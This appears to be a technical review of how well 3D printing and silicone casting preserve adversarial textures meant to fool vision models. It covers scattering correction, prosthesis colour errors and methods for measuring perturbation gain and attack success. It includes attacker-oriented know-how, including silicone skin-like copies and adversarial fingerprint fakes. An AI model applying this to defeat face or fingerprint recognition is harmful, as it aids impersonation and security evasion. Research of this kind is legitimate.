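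Ordinary sharpening has another disadvantage in resin. It adds dark material along edges, and the extra dark material absorbs light from the surrounding area. Elek and colleagues therefore changed the arrangement of the resins below the surface as well as the image on top. Their method starts with a target image and repeats a cycle of simulation and correction:

1. The software converts the target to colours the printer can reproduce, copies them down to a chosen depth and fills the rest of the block with white. It then halftones the block into the five resins.
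2. It simulates the appearance of the block from above under even white light. The simulation follows large numbers of random light paths through the voxels, using the measured absorption and scattering of each resin. This is a Monte Carlo simulation.
3. It subtracts the predicted image from the target, separately for red, green and blue. A negative difference means that the print would be too light at that point, and a positive one that it would be too dark.
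4. It corrects the block, working down from the top layer. Where the print is too light, it darkens the top layer by half the difference and goes deeper only if that layer can't get any darker. Where the print is too dark, it lightens the layers by the full amount.
5. It halftones the corrected block and runs the simulation again. The cycle stops when the predicted image no longer becomes more similar to the target, usually after 20 to 25 rounds.

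For example, if the target reflects 60% of red light at some point and the simulation predicts 70%, the software lowers the red value of the top layer there by 5 percentage points and checks the result. It makes only half the correction because darkening is hard to undo. No arrangement of lighter resin nearby can restore light that dark resin has absorbed.

Step 4 keeps dark resin close to the surface, where it blocks less light from neighbouring areas. The software also spreads any leftover lightening sideways, over a wider area at greater depths. This trims the edges of dark regions so that they narrow with depth. A black line becomes a wedge that is widest at the surface, which leaves more white resin under the area beside it.

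The method compares predicted and intended images with the structural similarity index, a score based on local brightness, contrast and pattern. The researchers chose it partly because the random noise in a Monte Carlo simulation doesn't easily distort the score.

### What the method achieved on flat slabs

The team printed flat slabs 10 millimetres thick on a J750 at 300 dots per inch. They needed a special printing mode from Stratasys to choose the resin in every voxel. To protect the pattern, they printed a few clear layers on top, then sanded the surface and sprayed it with lacquer.

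Their six main test images were two detailed drawings, two impressionist paintings and photographs of leaves and cork. They compared their optimised prints with the printer's standard output, a sharpened version of that output, and prints that used their own colour conversion without correcting for scattering. In the photographs, the optimised prints kept more detail than the others. Sharpening came close in some cases, mainly for low-contrast images. The optimised prints also kept their detail better than the sharpened ones in direct sunlight, although the simulation had assumed even lighting.

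The paper includes no sharpness score for the printed images, so the size of that improvement can only be judged by eye. It does report colour errors for a separate chart covering the range of red, green and blue values. The average Delta E 2000 was 9.2 for the standard driver, 4.1 for the team's colour conversion alone and 5.7 after the correction for scattering.

The comparison put the standard driver at a disadvantage, because it received the original chart while the team measured all three prints against a version adjusted to the gamut they had calculated. They also photographed the prints with a camera that they hadn't fully calibrated for colour. In the fairer comparison, between the team's own two prints, correcting for scattering increased the average colour error. They attribute this to a trade-off between accurate colour and accurate structure. Someone choosing between these two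 prints by Delta E 2000 would pick the one with more blur, which could be the wrong choice for an adversarial texture.

Optimising a slab measuring 42 by 42 by 10 millimetres took about an hour on a cluster of 100 quad-core processors, or roughly 400 core-hours. The simulation took up nearly all of that time, at about three minutes per round.

Some colour bleeding remained even in the optimised prints. Pale greys could come out with specks of colour, because the software sometimes mixed them from cyan, magenta and yellow. Restricting it to black and white resin solved this for greyscale images. The researchers considered placing barriers inside the block to stop light from crossing edges, but they had no resin opaque enough, and barriers would also have darkened the print. The biggest limitation was that the method worked only on flat, thick slabs.

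### Curved objects and thin parts

Sumin and colleagues, who included several of the same researchers, extended the method to complete 3D objects. They first tested the 2017 rule of placing dark resin near the surface. In simulated blocks 16 voxels across, they let a general optimisation method adjust every voxel without the rule, and it also moved dark material towards the surface. In one comparison, the general method had an image error of 0.120, against 0.152 for the rule, although the rule produced slightly sharper contrast. The team kept the rule because the general method was far too slow for a full-sized object.

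On a flat slab, every point on the surface has a straight column of voxels beneath it. On a curved object, these columns would intersect on the inside of a bend. The new method divides the object into shells of equal depth and links each voxel to the nearest point on the surface. In thin parts, it also links the voxel to points on other nearby surfaces, so that it takes account of one side when correcting the other. It lightens the object from the inside out, then darkens it from the surface in, which keeps dark resin from building up at depth.

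Wrapping a flat solution around the object works less well. In simulated images of a vase, it gave an average Delta E 2000 of 15, compared with 10 for a solution computed on the curved shape with the same correction rule.

If the two sides of a thin wall need very different colours, there may be no arrangement of resin that produces both. The team simulated 351 pairs of colours at each of ten thicknesses between 0.25 and 3 millimetres to find which pairs were possible. Before printing, their software replaces any impossible pair with the closest possible one. This makes the print more consistent but alters the texture. An adversarial texture and its clean counterpart could receive different adjustments, so the software might weaken the perturbation in thin parts.

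The researchers printed their test objects on a J750 and compared them with prints from the standard driver and from Cuttlefish, a commercial program which they understood to use Brunton and colleagues' approach. In photographs, their own prints were closer to the intended colours and showed more detail, especially on thin slabs.

All three programs failed to reproduce the orange on one object, a model cheetah with small orange areas next to black ones. The printer could make both colours as separate uniform areas, but when they were side by side at that scale, the black absorbed too much of the light needed to show the orange. Even the general optimisation found no arrangement that worked. The team suggests that this may be a physical limit of the resins. If so, even with better software, the same limit would apply to an adversarial texture with bright and dark colours packed closely together.

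### Replacing the simulation with a neural network

The simulation made these methods impractical for most users. In *Neural Acceleration of Scattering-Aware Color 3D Printing*, Rittig, Sumin and colleagues (2021) first tried the simplest shortcut, following fewer light paths. Cutting the paths per surface point from 512 to 4 reduced the computing time to prepare one object from over 3,000 core-hours to under 30. The average color error (Delta E 2000) rose from 8.43 to 12.15, less than they had expected from such noisy predictions.

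They then trained a neural network to predict the result of the full simulation. For each point on the surface, the network receives the absorption and scattering coefficients of the surrounding material in nine nested boxes. The smallest box is about a quarter of a millimetre across. Each subsequent box is twice as wide and represents the material more coarsely, up to about 65 millimetres. The network outputs the point's brightness in one colour channel, so the software runs it three times for a colour image.

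The training data came from simulations of cubes, spheres and slabs filled with random mixtures of the five J750 resins. The network processes all nine boxes with the same weights, after rescaling the material's density to match each box. It can share weights this way because a large block scatters light in the same way as a small block that is proportionally denser. This sharing helped the network handle materials outside its training data.

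For a vase 4 centimetres tall, one round of simulation took nearly 11 hours on a 32-thread processor. The network took 128 seconds on a desktop computer with a graphics card, about 300 times faster. An object typically needs 8 to 12 rounds, so the network cut the whole calculation from days to less than half an hour. The speed-up was smaller for objects with less material, down to 27 times for a slab 0.5 millimetres thick.

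On most of the test objects, prints from the network and from the full simulation were hard to tell apart. The exception was the thin slab, which was thinner than the training data's 1 millimetre minimum. Its print quality was closer to that of the noisy shortcut. The network also made errors on shapes with closed loops, and adding similar shapes to the training data didn't help. Both the network and the simulation that trained it assume perfect voxels, but real droplets may partly mix with their neighbours.

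Little sign of a newer approach has appeared since. *Design-Intent Compilation for Heterogeneous Fabrication* (2026), a paper on software for multi-material printing, lists scattering correction, its extension to complex shapes, its acceleration with neural networks, and gradient-based optimisation among existing methods. It leaves the final colour conversion to specialised tools like these.

None of the three scattering studies printed an adversarial texture, and nobody else seems to have tested these methods on one. A sharper print should preserve more of the perturbation, but the software is designed to match the whole image. A perturbation of a few levels adds little to the total difference between prediction and target, so the optimisation could stop while much of the perturbation is still missing. Halftoning also adds noise at each round, which could hide such a small difference.

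An attacker could instead optimise the arrangement of resin to make the target model err. The neural network makes this more realistic because it is differentiable, so software can calculate how changing the resin around a point would alter the brightness there. In principle, gradients could pass from the target model through the predicted appearance to the voxels. Rittig and colleagues published their code and training data, but they left using these gradients to arrange resin to future work.

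## What silicone and other skin-like materials change

There are no published measurements of an adversarial texture on silicone. The closest evidence comes from facial prostheses, such as artificial noses and ears. Prosthesis makers also have to put chosen colours on a soft, translucent object, and some have measured how far the results were from the design. But their aim is to match the surrounding skin, so these measurements cover average colour and don't show whether silicone would preserve a fine pattern.

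### Where the pigment ends up

Most facial prostheses are made mainly of medical-grade silicone, according to *Advancements in Soft-Tissue Prosthetics Part A*, and silicone is traditionally shaped by casting. To cast a nose, the makers in *Computer-aided design and fabrication of nasal prostheses* coat a 3D-printed mould with dish soap so that the nose comes out easily, then sprinkle red and brown microfibres on the surface to imitate small blood vessels and give an impression of depth. They fill the mould with silicone tinted to match the patient's skin and let it cure for at least four hours. Other makers place several layers of coloured silicone in the mould, according to *Evaluation of additive manufacturing processes in the production of oculo-palpebral prosthesis*.

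In a cast, the pigment runs through the whole object, and the mould transfers only the shape. Suppose an attacker prints a clean head and an adversarial head of the same shape, makes a mould of each and fills both with the same silicone. The two casts will look the same, so the observed perturbation will be zero. Fibres and tinted layers can imitate a vein or a blush, but nobody could use them to reproduce a texture map of a million texels.

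The attacker therefore has to add the texture after casting or use a process that keeps the printed colours. Prosthetists paint cured silicone to finish matching its colour when they fit a prosthesis. The pigment stays on the surface, so the silicone doesn't blur it unless the painter seals it under another layer. But a brush is too coarse to paint single texels, and a printed film has to stretch or fold to follow a curved object.

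Another method prints the colours first and adds the silicone afterwards. The Z Corp Z510, a powder printer, spreads starch in layers an eighth of a millimetre thick and jets coloured liquid binder onto each one. The makers brush the loose powder off the fragile print, then strengthen it by soaking it in silicone, which fills the spaces between the grains. The pigment stays in the starch, roughly in the position specified in the file. Zardawi and Xiao (2019), in *Optimization of Maxillofacial Prosthesis*, weighed blocks before and after soaking and found that the finished material was 41.5% starch and 58.5% silicone.

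Soaking the starch in silicone should change the colours for the same reason that oil makes paper darker and more see-through. Light bends less when it passes between starch and silicone than between starch and air, so the grains scatter less of it back to the surface. More of the light can then travel deeper and sideways, which would blur the pattern. There seem to be no measurements of this blur in infiltrated starch. A test on plaster prints is consistent with the colour change, as glue and epoxy resin reduced the prints' lightness and chroma.

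Zardawi and Xiao found that silicone soaked only 1.35 millimetres into 2-centimetre cubes in 25 minutes at normal air pressure, but reached 8.65 millimetres at 3 bar. A typical prosthesis is 2 to 3 millimetres thick, so silicone entering from both sides at normal pressure could leave a thin dry core in the thickest parts. Electron microscope images also showed gaps around the starch grains, because silicone repels water and starch attracts it. Dry starch and air gaps scatter more light than starch surrounded by silicone, so uneven soaking could make one area paler than another even if the file gave them the same colour.

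Soft printable materials avoid the copying step. *Color translation from monoscopic photogrammetry +ID Methodology* describes a facial prosthesis printed by PolyJet, the Stratasys form of material jetting, which can assign a colour to each voxel. The pigment is in the resin droplets, as it is in a rigid print, so halftoning and scattering affect both. But soft resins differ from medical silicone. Elek and colleagues measured scattering in the rigid Vero resins, so their values may not apply to soft ones.

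Silicone itself can also be printed. *Main Applications and Recent Research Progresses of Additive Manufacturing in Dentistry* reports that researchers printed an acceptable temporary nose for a 40-year-old woman. However, Xiao, Wuerger and colleagues (2016) wrote in *Colour Image Reproduction for 3D Printing Facial Prostheses* that printers for elastic materials then offered only a limited range of colours.

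### How a layer of silicone reduces contrast

Prosthesis makers choose translucent silicone because skin is translucent. If a layer of it covers a pattern, some light returns from the silicone without ever reaching the pattern, and the rest has to pass through the silicone twice. Both effects reduce contrast. For large, uniform areas, a simple formula gives the reflectance that a camera would see:

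R_obs = R_s + T²R / (1 − R_s R)

R is the reflectance of the bare pattern, the share of light it reflects. R_s is the share the silicone layer reflects on its own, and T is the share the layer lets through.

The formula adds up the light from each possible path. The silicone reflects a share R_s of the incoming light directly. A share T passes through to the pattern, which reflects R of it, and T of that reflected light gets back out, so this path contributes T²R. The silicone also reflects some of the light back down to the pattern for another round trip. Each extra trip multiplies the contribution by R_s R, and summing all the trips gives T²R / (1 − R_s R).

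Suppose R_s is 0.2 and T is 0.7, so the silicone absorbs the remaining 10%. Two neighbouring areas with reflectances of 0.40 and 0.50 will appear as about 0.413 and 0.472. The difference falls from 0.10 to 0.059, so about 59% of the contrast remains, while the average reflectance barely changes, from 0.450 to 0.443.

The result depends on how dark the pattern is and how thick the silicone is:

| Bare pattern | Through the silicone | Contrast kept | Contrast kept at twice the thickness |
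|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05, 0.15 | 0.225, 0.276 | 51% | 28% |
| 0.40, 0.50 | 0.413, 0.472 | 59% | 35% |
| 0.80, 0.90 | 0.667, 0.738 | 71% | 47% |

A silicone coat lightens dark areas and darkens light ones. Patterns on dark surfaces lose the most contrast, and a second coat of the same silicone removes much of the contrast that remains after the first. If a coat varies in thickness, the perturbation will be stronger in some places than in others.

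Skin-coloured silicone also affects some colours more than others, because it absorbs more blue light than red. Assuming R_s = 0.2 and T = 0.75 for red light, and R_s = 0.1 and T = 0.5 for blue, the pattern in the middle row would keep 68% of its contrast in red but only 27% in blue. Yellow patterns should therefore lose the most contrast, although they had the advantage in white resin.

The tint also matters when the silicone is underneath the pattern, because the silicone replaces the white base behind the ink. Suppose two areas of ink reflect 40% and 50% of blue light on a base that reflects 90% of it. On skin-coloured silicone that reflects only 35%, the same inks would reflect about 16% and 19%, which leaves 39% of the original difference. A white undercoat would solve this but would make the object look less like skin.

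All these figures leave out sideways spreading. If the silicone and the print together blurred the pattern as much as the single Gaussian in the earlier resin example, stripes with a 2-millimetre period would keep 64% of the 59%, or about 38%. The formula also doesn't describe the inside of an infiltrated print, where silicone surrounds the pigment instead of covering it, but it could apply to any silicone film left on the outside after soaking.

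### Colour errors in facial prostheses

The colour measurements most relevant to printed textures come from prints infiltrated with silicone. For the doctoral thesis *Characterisation of Implant Supported Soft Tissue Prostheses Produced with 3D Colour Printing*, Zardawi (2012) measured 13 silicone discs in skin shades from light to dark, converted the readings to red, green and blue values, printed a starch copy of each disc and soaked it in translucent silicone. The colour difference between original and copy averaged 7.5 and ranged from 3.4 to 12.2, measured as straight-line distance in CIELAB, not Delta E 2000. Xiao and colleagues consider a distance of about 3 to 4 acceptable for prostheses.

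Light shades generally came out darker and dark shades lighter, as the layer formula would predict. The lightest and darkest original discs were 39 L* units apart, but their copies were only 19 apart. Zardawi also printed the 13 shades in plaster and soaked them in cyanoacrylate, the adhesive in superglue. In that set, the same two shades were 18 units apart. Both sets used the same simple conversion from measured colours to printer values, which is a more likely cause than the silicone.

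Zardawi then built a colour profile for the starch prints by printing a chart of 254 colours, soaking it in silicone, waiting 24 hours and measuring each patch. Because the chart was soaked in silicone like the discs, the profile could correct for the silicone's effect on colour as well as the printer's. The profile reduced the average error from 7.5 to 4.3. However, the test shades seem to have been among the 254 colours used to fit the profile, so new colours might have larger errors.

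A profile like this is specific to its equipment. Zardawi cites a comparison in which colours printed on the Z510 and on a later model from the same manufacturer, the Z650, differed by an average of 4. An earlier test on the Z510 found clearly noticeable colour differences between horizontal and vertical surfaces of the same print.

Zardawi tinted silicone in two shades, soaked plain starch discs in it, and compared them with discs of the pure silicone. The light shade differed in colour by only 2.3, but the dark one differed by 8.4, almost entirely because it came out darker. On a patterned print, the tint would colour the whole texture and could weaken the pattern at the wavelengths the tint absorbs.

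Xiao and colleagues tested something closer to copying a finished object. They printed a chart of 14 skin colours, captured it with a 3D camera and printed it again. When they sent the camera's colours to the printer without colour correction, the average error was 20.8. Correcting for both the camera and the printer reduced it to 4.5, although the largest error was still 11.1. The original chart came from the same kind of printer, so the printer could reproduce all its colours. An adversarial texture made on another printer could be harder to copy if some of its colours were outside the Z510's gamut.

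Zardawi measured skin colour at nine places on the bodies of 437 people, nearly all of them Caucasian, Chinese or Middle Eastern, and found that the printer's gamut covered the range found in these three groups. This should help with a clean skin texture, but it might help less with an adversarial one, because the optimisation can produce colours outside the skin range unless the attacker restricts it.

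Colour errors are larger for facial prostheses than for test charts. In *Colour quality of facial prostheses in additive manufacturing*, the mean Delta E 2000 was 1.6 for the colours used to fit the best profile, 3.6 for a new chart of 110 skin tones and about 7.2 for prostheses of three people's faces. Faces are curved, and living skin changes colour with temperature and emotion, so the printing and the silicone account for only part of the 7.2. The printed skin tones were also more saturated than the originals, so silicone infiltration doesn't always dull a print, at least when a profile corrects the colours.

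The researchers also printed each face as a flat sheet, using the same image and colour conversion. On the Caucasian participant's forehead, the error was 6.5 for the 3D print and 18.5 for the flat one. The other gaps were smaller, and three people are too few to establish a general rule, but the result is a reason not to rely on a flat test print to predict the colours of a 3D object.

The calculated errors also varied with the lighting. Across nine standard light sources, they ranged from 3.5 to 6.9 for the Caucasian prosthesis and from 4.5 to 9.2 for the Chinese ones. The light reflected from the printed skin had peaks at about 490 and 590 nanometres, possibly because of the pigments or the base material, and a camera may not respond to these peaks as the eye does.

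Researchers disagree about which skin colours are hardest to reproduce. *Digitization in Skin Shade Matching for Maxillofacial Prostheses*, a systematic review, describes studies that found lower accuracy for dark skin and one that found the opposite. The choice of material may explain some of the disagreement. In Zardawi's starch prints, the five African and Caribbean shades had an average error of 9.5, compared with 6.2 for the other eight. In plaster, the same five shades averaged 7.1 and the other eight averaged 9.2.

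### Gloss, adhesion and changes in shape

Highlights can hide the pattern on shiny silicone, as they can on a glossy print. Xiao and colleagues mention mattifying agents, which prosthetists apply to make the surface look more natural. The colour errors in these studies say little about how much highlights would affect an adversarial texture. Zardawi, and Xiao and colleagues, measured colour under light from all directions and included surface reflection, which spreads the effect of gloss over the whole reading. In a photograph taken under one lamp, the same gloss can turn a small area white and barely change the rest.

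Ink printed on cured silicone may not stay in place. Silicone has a low surface energy, so many liquids form beads on it instead of spreading out. Beading would break up fine detail before the ink dried, and the dry ink could later crack or peel. The prosthesis studies give no figures for these effects. They are probably a smaller problem for infiltrated prints, where the colour is in the starch before the silicone is added.

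Silicone can also shrink as it cures. If a cast 20 centimetres wide shrank by 0.5%, it would be 1 millimetre too narrow. That should make little difference to the target model, because the object's apparent size already varies between photographs. But a pattern sized for the mould would no longer line up with the cast's features, and the cast would be harder to compare with the original design. If texels are 0.3 millimetres wide, the error is more than three texels, and a shift of just one is enough to invert a checkerboard with one-texel squares.

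Stretching distorts the pattern more than shrinkage would. If a wearer's movement stretches the silicone by 10% in one direction, the pattern becomes 10% longer and about 5% narrower, because silicone keeps nearly the same volume. The material also becomes about 5% thinner, which slightly reduces the amount of pigment or covering silicone at each point. A texture that works on a still face might therefore fail when the wearer smiles. Infiltrated prints should distort less, since Zardawi and Xiao found that they were harder than pure silicone and could not stretch as far before breaking. They also tore more easily.

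### Colour change with age

Silicone changes colour when exposed to ultraviolet light, air pollution, heat and humidity. *Classification, History, and Future Prospects of Maxillofacial Prosthesis* describes silicone prostheses that need replacing after only about six months. *Effect of vulcanization temperature and dental stone colour on colour degradation* reports that disinfectants and everyday stains also discolour silicone, and suggests that heat during curing may affect the pigments. If so, two casts from the same batch of coloured silicone could differ from the start when cured at different temperatures.

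Zardawi found that infiltrated starch changed colour more than pure silicone in both outdoor and accelerated weathering tests, and recommended replacing these prostheses every 6 to 12 months. Neither test reproduced normal wear, so the results are better for comparing the two materials than for predicting how quickly a particular object would fade.

An attacker who photographs an object within a few days of making it will probably avoid most of these changes. In an experiment that lasts for months, the clean and adversarial objects would need to match in age, storage and exposure to light. Otherwise, some of the apparent perturbation could come from one object ageing faster than the other.

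### Fingerprint phantoms and adversarial fingerprints

Casting is much better at copying relief than colour. Researchers test fingerprint sensors with phantoms, which are artificial fingers with a known ridge pattern. *Universal 3D Wearable Fingerprint Targets* (2017) describes making them with a mould and a separate inner finger, both coated with silicone release agent. The makers let the coating dry for 15 minutes, assemble the parts, add the casting material and remove the phantom after 72 hours. One mould can produce hundreds of phantoms. For some sensors, a simple mixture of pigment and PDMS, a common silicone, is enough. Laser-engraved and machined moulds have also produced accurate, consistent ridges in silicone.

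The ridges on a human finger are roughly half a millimetre apart. Colour stripes with that spacing kept less than 0.1% of their contrast in the earlier resin example, so a silicone copy could preserve relief at a scale where colour would be lost. Small ridges also cast shadows and catch the light, which a camera may record. An attacker might be able to use these effects, but they can also distort the texture, because a mould taken from a 3D print will copy the print's layer lines. Infiltrated prints are less suited to fine relief. Xiao and colleagues note that coarse powder loses details such as pores and wrinkles, even when the design file contains them.

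Adversarial attacks on face recognition have used 3D-printed pieces that an attacker pastes onto the face, such as those in *Towards Effective Adversarial Textured 3D Meshes on Physical Face Recognition* (2023). The nearest work that involves copying skin is on fingerprints. *Realistic Fingerprint Presentation Attacks Based on an Adversarial Approach* describes attacks in which researchers compute an adversarial fingerprint image, make a physical fake from it and present the fake to a sensor. Making the fake can alter the position and characteristics of the minutiae, the points where ridges end or branch. Recognition systems use these points to identify people, so the fake may no longer match the person it was meant to imitate. However, this damage is to the positions of ridges and does not show how much colour contrast a copy would lose.

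## How the difference between the expected and the observed perturbation is measured

Badar et al. and Zardawi measured colour errors by comparing a print with its intended colours, not with a matched clean print. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of the observed perturbation on a 3D-printed adversarial object, but researchers have tried most of the individual steps on paper, vinyl or plain printed samples.

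### Making the measurement

A full measurement would have seven steps:

1. Print the adversarial texture and the matched clean print in the same material, position and finish, preferably in one job.
2. Place a colour chart with known values and a plain white card beside the object.
3. Fix the lamp and the camera, lock the exposure, focus and white balance, and photograph both prints in the same position. A curved object needs several views.
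4. Use the white card to correct uneven lighting and the chart to convert the camera's values to CIELAB.
5. Align each photograph with the texture map, so that every measured colour belongs to a known texel.
6. Subtract the clean print's colours from the adversarial print's, texel by texel, and compare the result with the expected perturbation.
7. Repeat with several prints of each texture, and also subtract the clean prints from one another.

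Kurakin and colleagues used a simple form of steps 1 and 5. They printed clean and adversarial images in pairs, several pairs to a sheet, with a QR code in each corner. Software found the four codes, warped the photograph to put them in the right places and cropped out the images. If it missed a code, the team discarded the photograph, which typically removed 3 to 6% of the images. They deliberately left the lighting and camera angle uncontrolled to test whether attacks survive ordinary photography, but measuring a print requires controlling both.

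Shrestha and colleagues photographed model cars with and without a decal from the same position, so both pictures had the same lighting, camera angle and automatic exposure. Such a pair is good for testing a target model, but measuring the perturbation would require comparing the decal with an unmodified one from the same printer rather than with a bare roof.

Simple mistakes can also spoil alignment. Shrestha and colleagues reassembled their frame of markers incorrectly, so its width was 0.55 times its height when it should have been square. They instead used the car's known length to calculate the camera's distance. An object's own dimensions are therefore a useful check on the markers.

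Camera noise limits how small a perturbation one can measure. Biton, Shams and colleagues (2025), in *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*, photographed an unchanging laboratory scene with three cameras at 30-second intervals. On average, 78% of the pixels changed between consecutive shots. They also compared three digital patches with photographs of the same patches printed as stickers, found that 99.34% of the pixels differed, and attributed this to printing. The count is weak evidence that printing was the cause, because most pixels would probably have differed even with a perfect printer.

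Averaging several photographs of each print reduces the camera noise in the measurement. If a perturbation is plus or minus 4 levels and the camera's noise has a standard deviation of 3, subtracting one photograph from another leaves noise of about 4.2, which is more than the perturbation. Averaging 16 photographs of each print before subtracting reduces the noise to about 1.1.

Extra photographs do not account for differences between prints. *Refractive index retrieval of 3D printed materials for photonic applications* (2026) measured light passing through thin filament-printed samples, and used three samples of each material at each thickness because the printer could not control thickness exactly. With three adversarial and three clean prints, there are nine ways to subtract a clean print from an adversarial one, and three ways to pair the clean prints with each other. If the clean prints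 differ from one another as much as they differ from the adversarial ones, the experiment can't distinguish the perturbation from ordinary variation.

### Spectrophotometers, scanners and cameras

A spectrophotometer shines light on a small spot and measures how much comes back at each wavelength. It is the standard instrument for measuring colour on paper, but it measures translucent resin as too dark. *Redefining A in RGBA* (Urban, Tanksale and colleagues, 2017) shows how strongly this error, called edge loss, depends on the sizes of the lit and measured areas. If the instrument lights and measures the same 2-millimetre-wide circle, it misses the light that escapes sideways. If it lights a circle 8 millimetres wide and measures only the middle 2, light from the surrounding area replaces much of the loss.

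The surface behind the sample also affects the measurement. Urban and colleagues use a black backing when measuring the sideways travel of light, so that nothing reflects from the back, but recommend a white one when measuring colour, because colour prints usually have a white core. These biases don't fully cancel in the subtraction, because the two textures use different resins, which lose different amounts of light.

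A spectrophotometer's measuring spot is also too large for fine patterns. A 2-millimetre circle averages everything inside it, so even on a perfect print it would record 72% of the contrast of smooth stripes with a 4-millimetre period and only 18% with a 2-millimetre period. Spectrophotometers are better for measuring the large uniform patches of a colour chart.

Flatbed scanners record a whole pattern in one scan, with the same lighting and geometry every time. Shrestha and colleagues scanned their printed colour chart and used markers at its corners to straighten the image. A scanner can't focus on most of a curved object. It also usually lights only a narrow strip at a time, so edge loss could affect its readings on resin too.

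Complete objects have to be measured with cameras. Brunton and colleagues photographed their resin chart with a camera whose sensors had nearly the same colour responses as the human eye. They lit the chart with diffuse artificial daylight, corrected for uneven illumination and fitted a polynomial to convert the camera's values to standard colour coordinates. The remaining errors were within the range of differences between spectrophotometers measuring opaque materials. An ordinary phone would be less accurate, especially if its software sharpens the picture, because sharpening can restore contrast that the print has lost.

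### Gain, direction and residual

Once the photographs are aligned, the calculation is short. Take one texel with a designed colour of L* = 60, a* = 10 and b* = 20 in the clean texture, and suppose the adversarial texture changes it to (60, 18, 14). The table compares two invented printers:

| | Clean texel | Adversarial texel | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | (60, 10, 20) | (60, 18, 14) | (0, 8, −6) |
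| Printer A | (52, 6, 14) | (51, 10, 10) | (−1, 4, −4) |
| Printer B | (60, 10, 20) | (60, 11, 19) | (0, 1, −1) |

Printer A's clean texel is 10.8 units from the design in straight-line CIELAB distance, and its adversarial texel is 12.7 units away. Both errors are larger than the perturbation, which is 10 units long. However, much of the error is a shift that both prints share, and subtracting the clean print from the adversarial one removes that shift. Three numbers describe the error that remains.

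The gain is the share of the expected perturbation d that is present in the observed perturbation d_obs:

gain = (d_obs · d) / (d · d) = (0 + 32 + 24) / 100 = 0.56

The cosine similarity compares their directions and ignores their lengths. It is 1 if the two differences point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite:

cosine = (d_obs · d) / (|d_obs| |d|) = 56 / (5.74 × 10) ≈ 0.97

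The residual is what remains of d_obs after subtracting the weakened copy of d. Here it is d_obs − 0.56d = (−1, −0.48, −0.64), with a length of about 1.3. Printer A nearly halved the perturbation's strength but kept its direction.

Printer B reproduces the clean colour perfectly and misses the adversarial colour by 8.6, so its colour error is lower on both. But its gain is only 0.14, so anyone who chose it for its low colour error would lose most of the perturbation.

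For a whole texture, the same formulas apply, with the products summed over every texel. However, different distortions can produce the same overall gain. A gain of 0.56 could mean that the entire pattern is at 56% strength, or that dull areas are nearly intact and vivid ones have vanished because the printer clipped their colours. Calculating the gain separately for different colours and parts of the object would distinguish these cases.

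Errors in the measurement can look like errors in the print. If the alignment is off by a distance e, stripes with a period of p appear to have a gain of cos(2πe/p), even on a perfect print. A 0.25-millimetre error gives 2-millimetre stripes an apparent gain of 0.71. For the 0.59-millimetre pattern discussed earlier, the same error gives an apparent gain of −0.89, as if the printer had swapped light and dark. Over many texels, random camera noise leaves the gain almost unchanged but lengthens d_obs, which lowers the cosine. Noise with a typical length of 5 CIELAB units per texel would reduce Printer A's cosine from 0.97 to about 0.74.

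Subtracting one print's measured colours from the other's doesn't cancel lighting errors either, because lighting multiplies the colour values and subtraction removes only errors added equally to both. CIELAB takes the cube root of light intensity, so photographing both prints at half the intended brightness would shrink the measured difference by about 21% unless the white card is used to correct for it.

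These calculations need straight-line CIELAB differences, because Delta E 2000 gives a distance but no direction. Urban and colleagues explain that colour spaces like CIELAB match perception well only for small differences, since people perceive one large step as smaller than the sum of its halves. The target model also doesn't process colour as people do, so it would be sensible to repeat the calculation in the red, green and blue values that the model receives.

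### Measuring contrast by spatial frequency

Printing usually weakens fine detail more than coarse detail, so it is useful to know the gain at each scale. A Fourier transform splits a perturbation into smooth stripes of different periods and directions. If D(f) and D_obs(f) are the transforms of the expected and observed perturbations in one colour channel at spatial frequency f, then

gain(f) = Re[D_obs(f) · D(f)*] / |D(f)|²

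where the asterisk marks the complex conjugate and Re takes the real part. This is the same gain as before, calculated for one set of stripes at a time.

Suppose half of a perturbation's energy is in stripes with an 8-millimetre period and half in stripes with a 1-millimetre period. The long-tailed blur from the resin example leaves the wider stripes with 77% of their contrast and the narrower ones with 12%. The overall gain is the average, about 0.45, and the cosine is 0.81. A printer that weakened every stripe to 45% would have the same overall gain but a cosine of 1. An attacker could compensate for that uniform loss with a stronger design, if the printer's gamut allowed it. Compensating for the blur's effect on the 1-millimetre stripes would require designing them with more than eight times the contrast.

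The formula becomes unreliable where the design contains little energy, because noise dominates the result. Printing a separate chart of stripes with known periods and contrasts avoids this. The chart should include several colours, since light travels different distances in different resins, and it should match the object's thickness and core.

No curve of this kind seems to have been published for a colour 3D print. The edge-loss test by Urban and colleagues comes closest. It measures the difference in lightness between readings taken with the narrow and the wide circle of light. This difference grows as more light moves sideways. They also cite research suggesting that people recognise translucency partly by its low contrast in fine detail. The test is quick and uses a commercial instrument, but it gives only one number per material, so it can't show how much of a 1-millimetre or 4-millimetre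 pattern survives.

The frequencies worth measuring depend on the target's camera. In the aerial example from Shrestha and colleagues, the camera can't record stripes with a period below about 11 centimetres. Before testing a decal, their software filters out detail too fine for the camera to record. A material that blurs colours over a few millimetres would make no noticeable difference to that attack.

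### Measuring the effect on the target model

Attack success rate is the share of test images on which the perturbation causes the error being counted. Shrestha and colleagues include only vehicles that the model detects without the decal, and if there are none, they report the rate as undefined rather than zero. They also subtract the failures that an ordinary decal of the same size causes.

Wu, Lim and colleagues (2019), in *Making an Invisibility Cloak*, tested posters meant to hide people from detectors, models that find objects in a picture and draw boxes around them. They counted an attack as a success if there was no box around the person, a partial success if the box covered less than half of the person, and a failure otherwise. Because these outcomes depend on the confidence threshold for drawing a box, they also reported average precision, a standard score that covers all thresholds.

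A success rate based on a confidence threshold can obscure how much of a patch's effect survives printing. Biton and colleagues made patches for five objects and tested each object with two detectors. Average confidence was 0.97 without a patch, 0.66 with the patch pasted in digitally and 0.90 with the patch printed on heavy paper by a $35,000 press. The printed patches kept less than a quarter of the digital effect. With a confidence threshold of 0.5, the digital patches would have hidden the object in 2 of the 10 combinations of object and detector, and the printed patches in none. The success rate would have fallen from 20% to zero, even though the printed patches still lowered average confidence.

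Their sample is small, and in one case confidence in a potted plant was higher with the printed patch (0.87) than with no patch (0.81). *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) uses another continuous measure, the model's loss. Digital perturbations always increased it, while printed ones were less effective. The paper suggests this is partly because physical distortion leaves the attacker a narrower range of pixel values.

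For printed classifier attacks, Kurakin and colleagues introduced the destruction rate in 2016. In their formula, C is 1 if the model classifies an image correctly and 0 if it does not, X is a clean image, X_adv is its adversarial version and T is the process of printing and photographing it:

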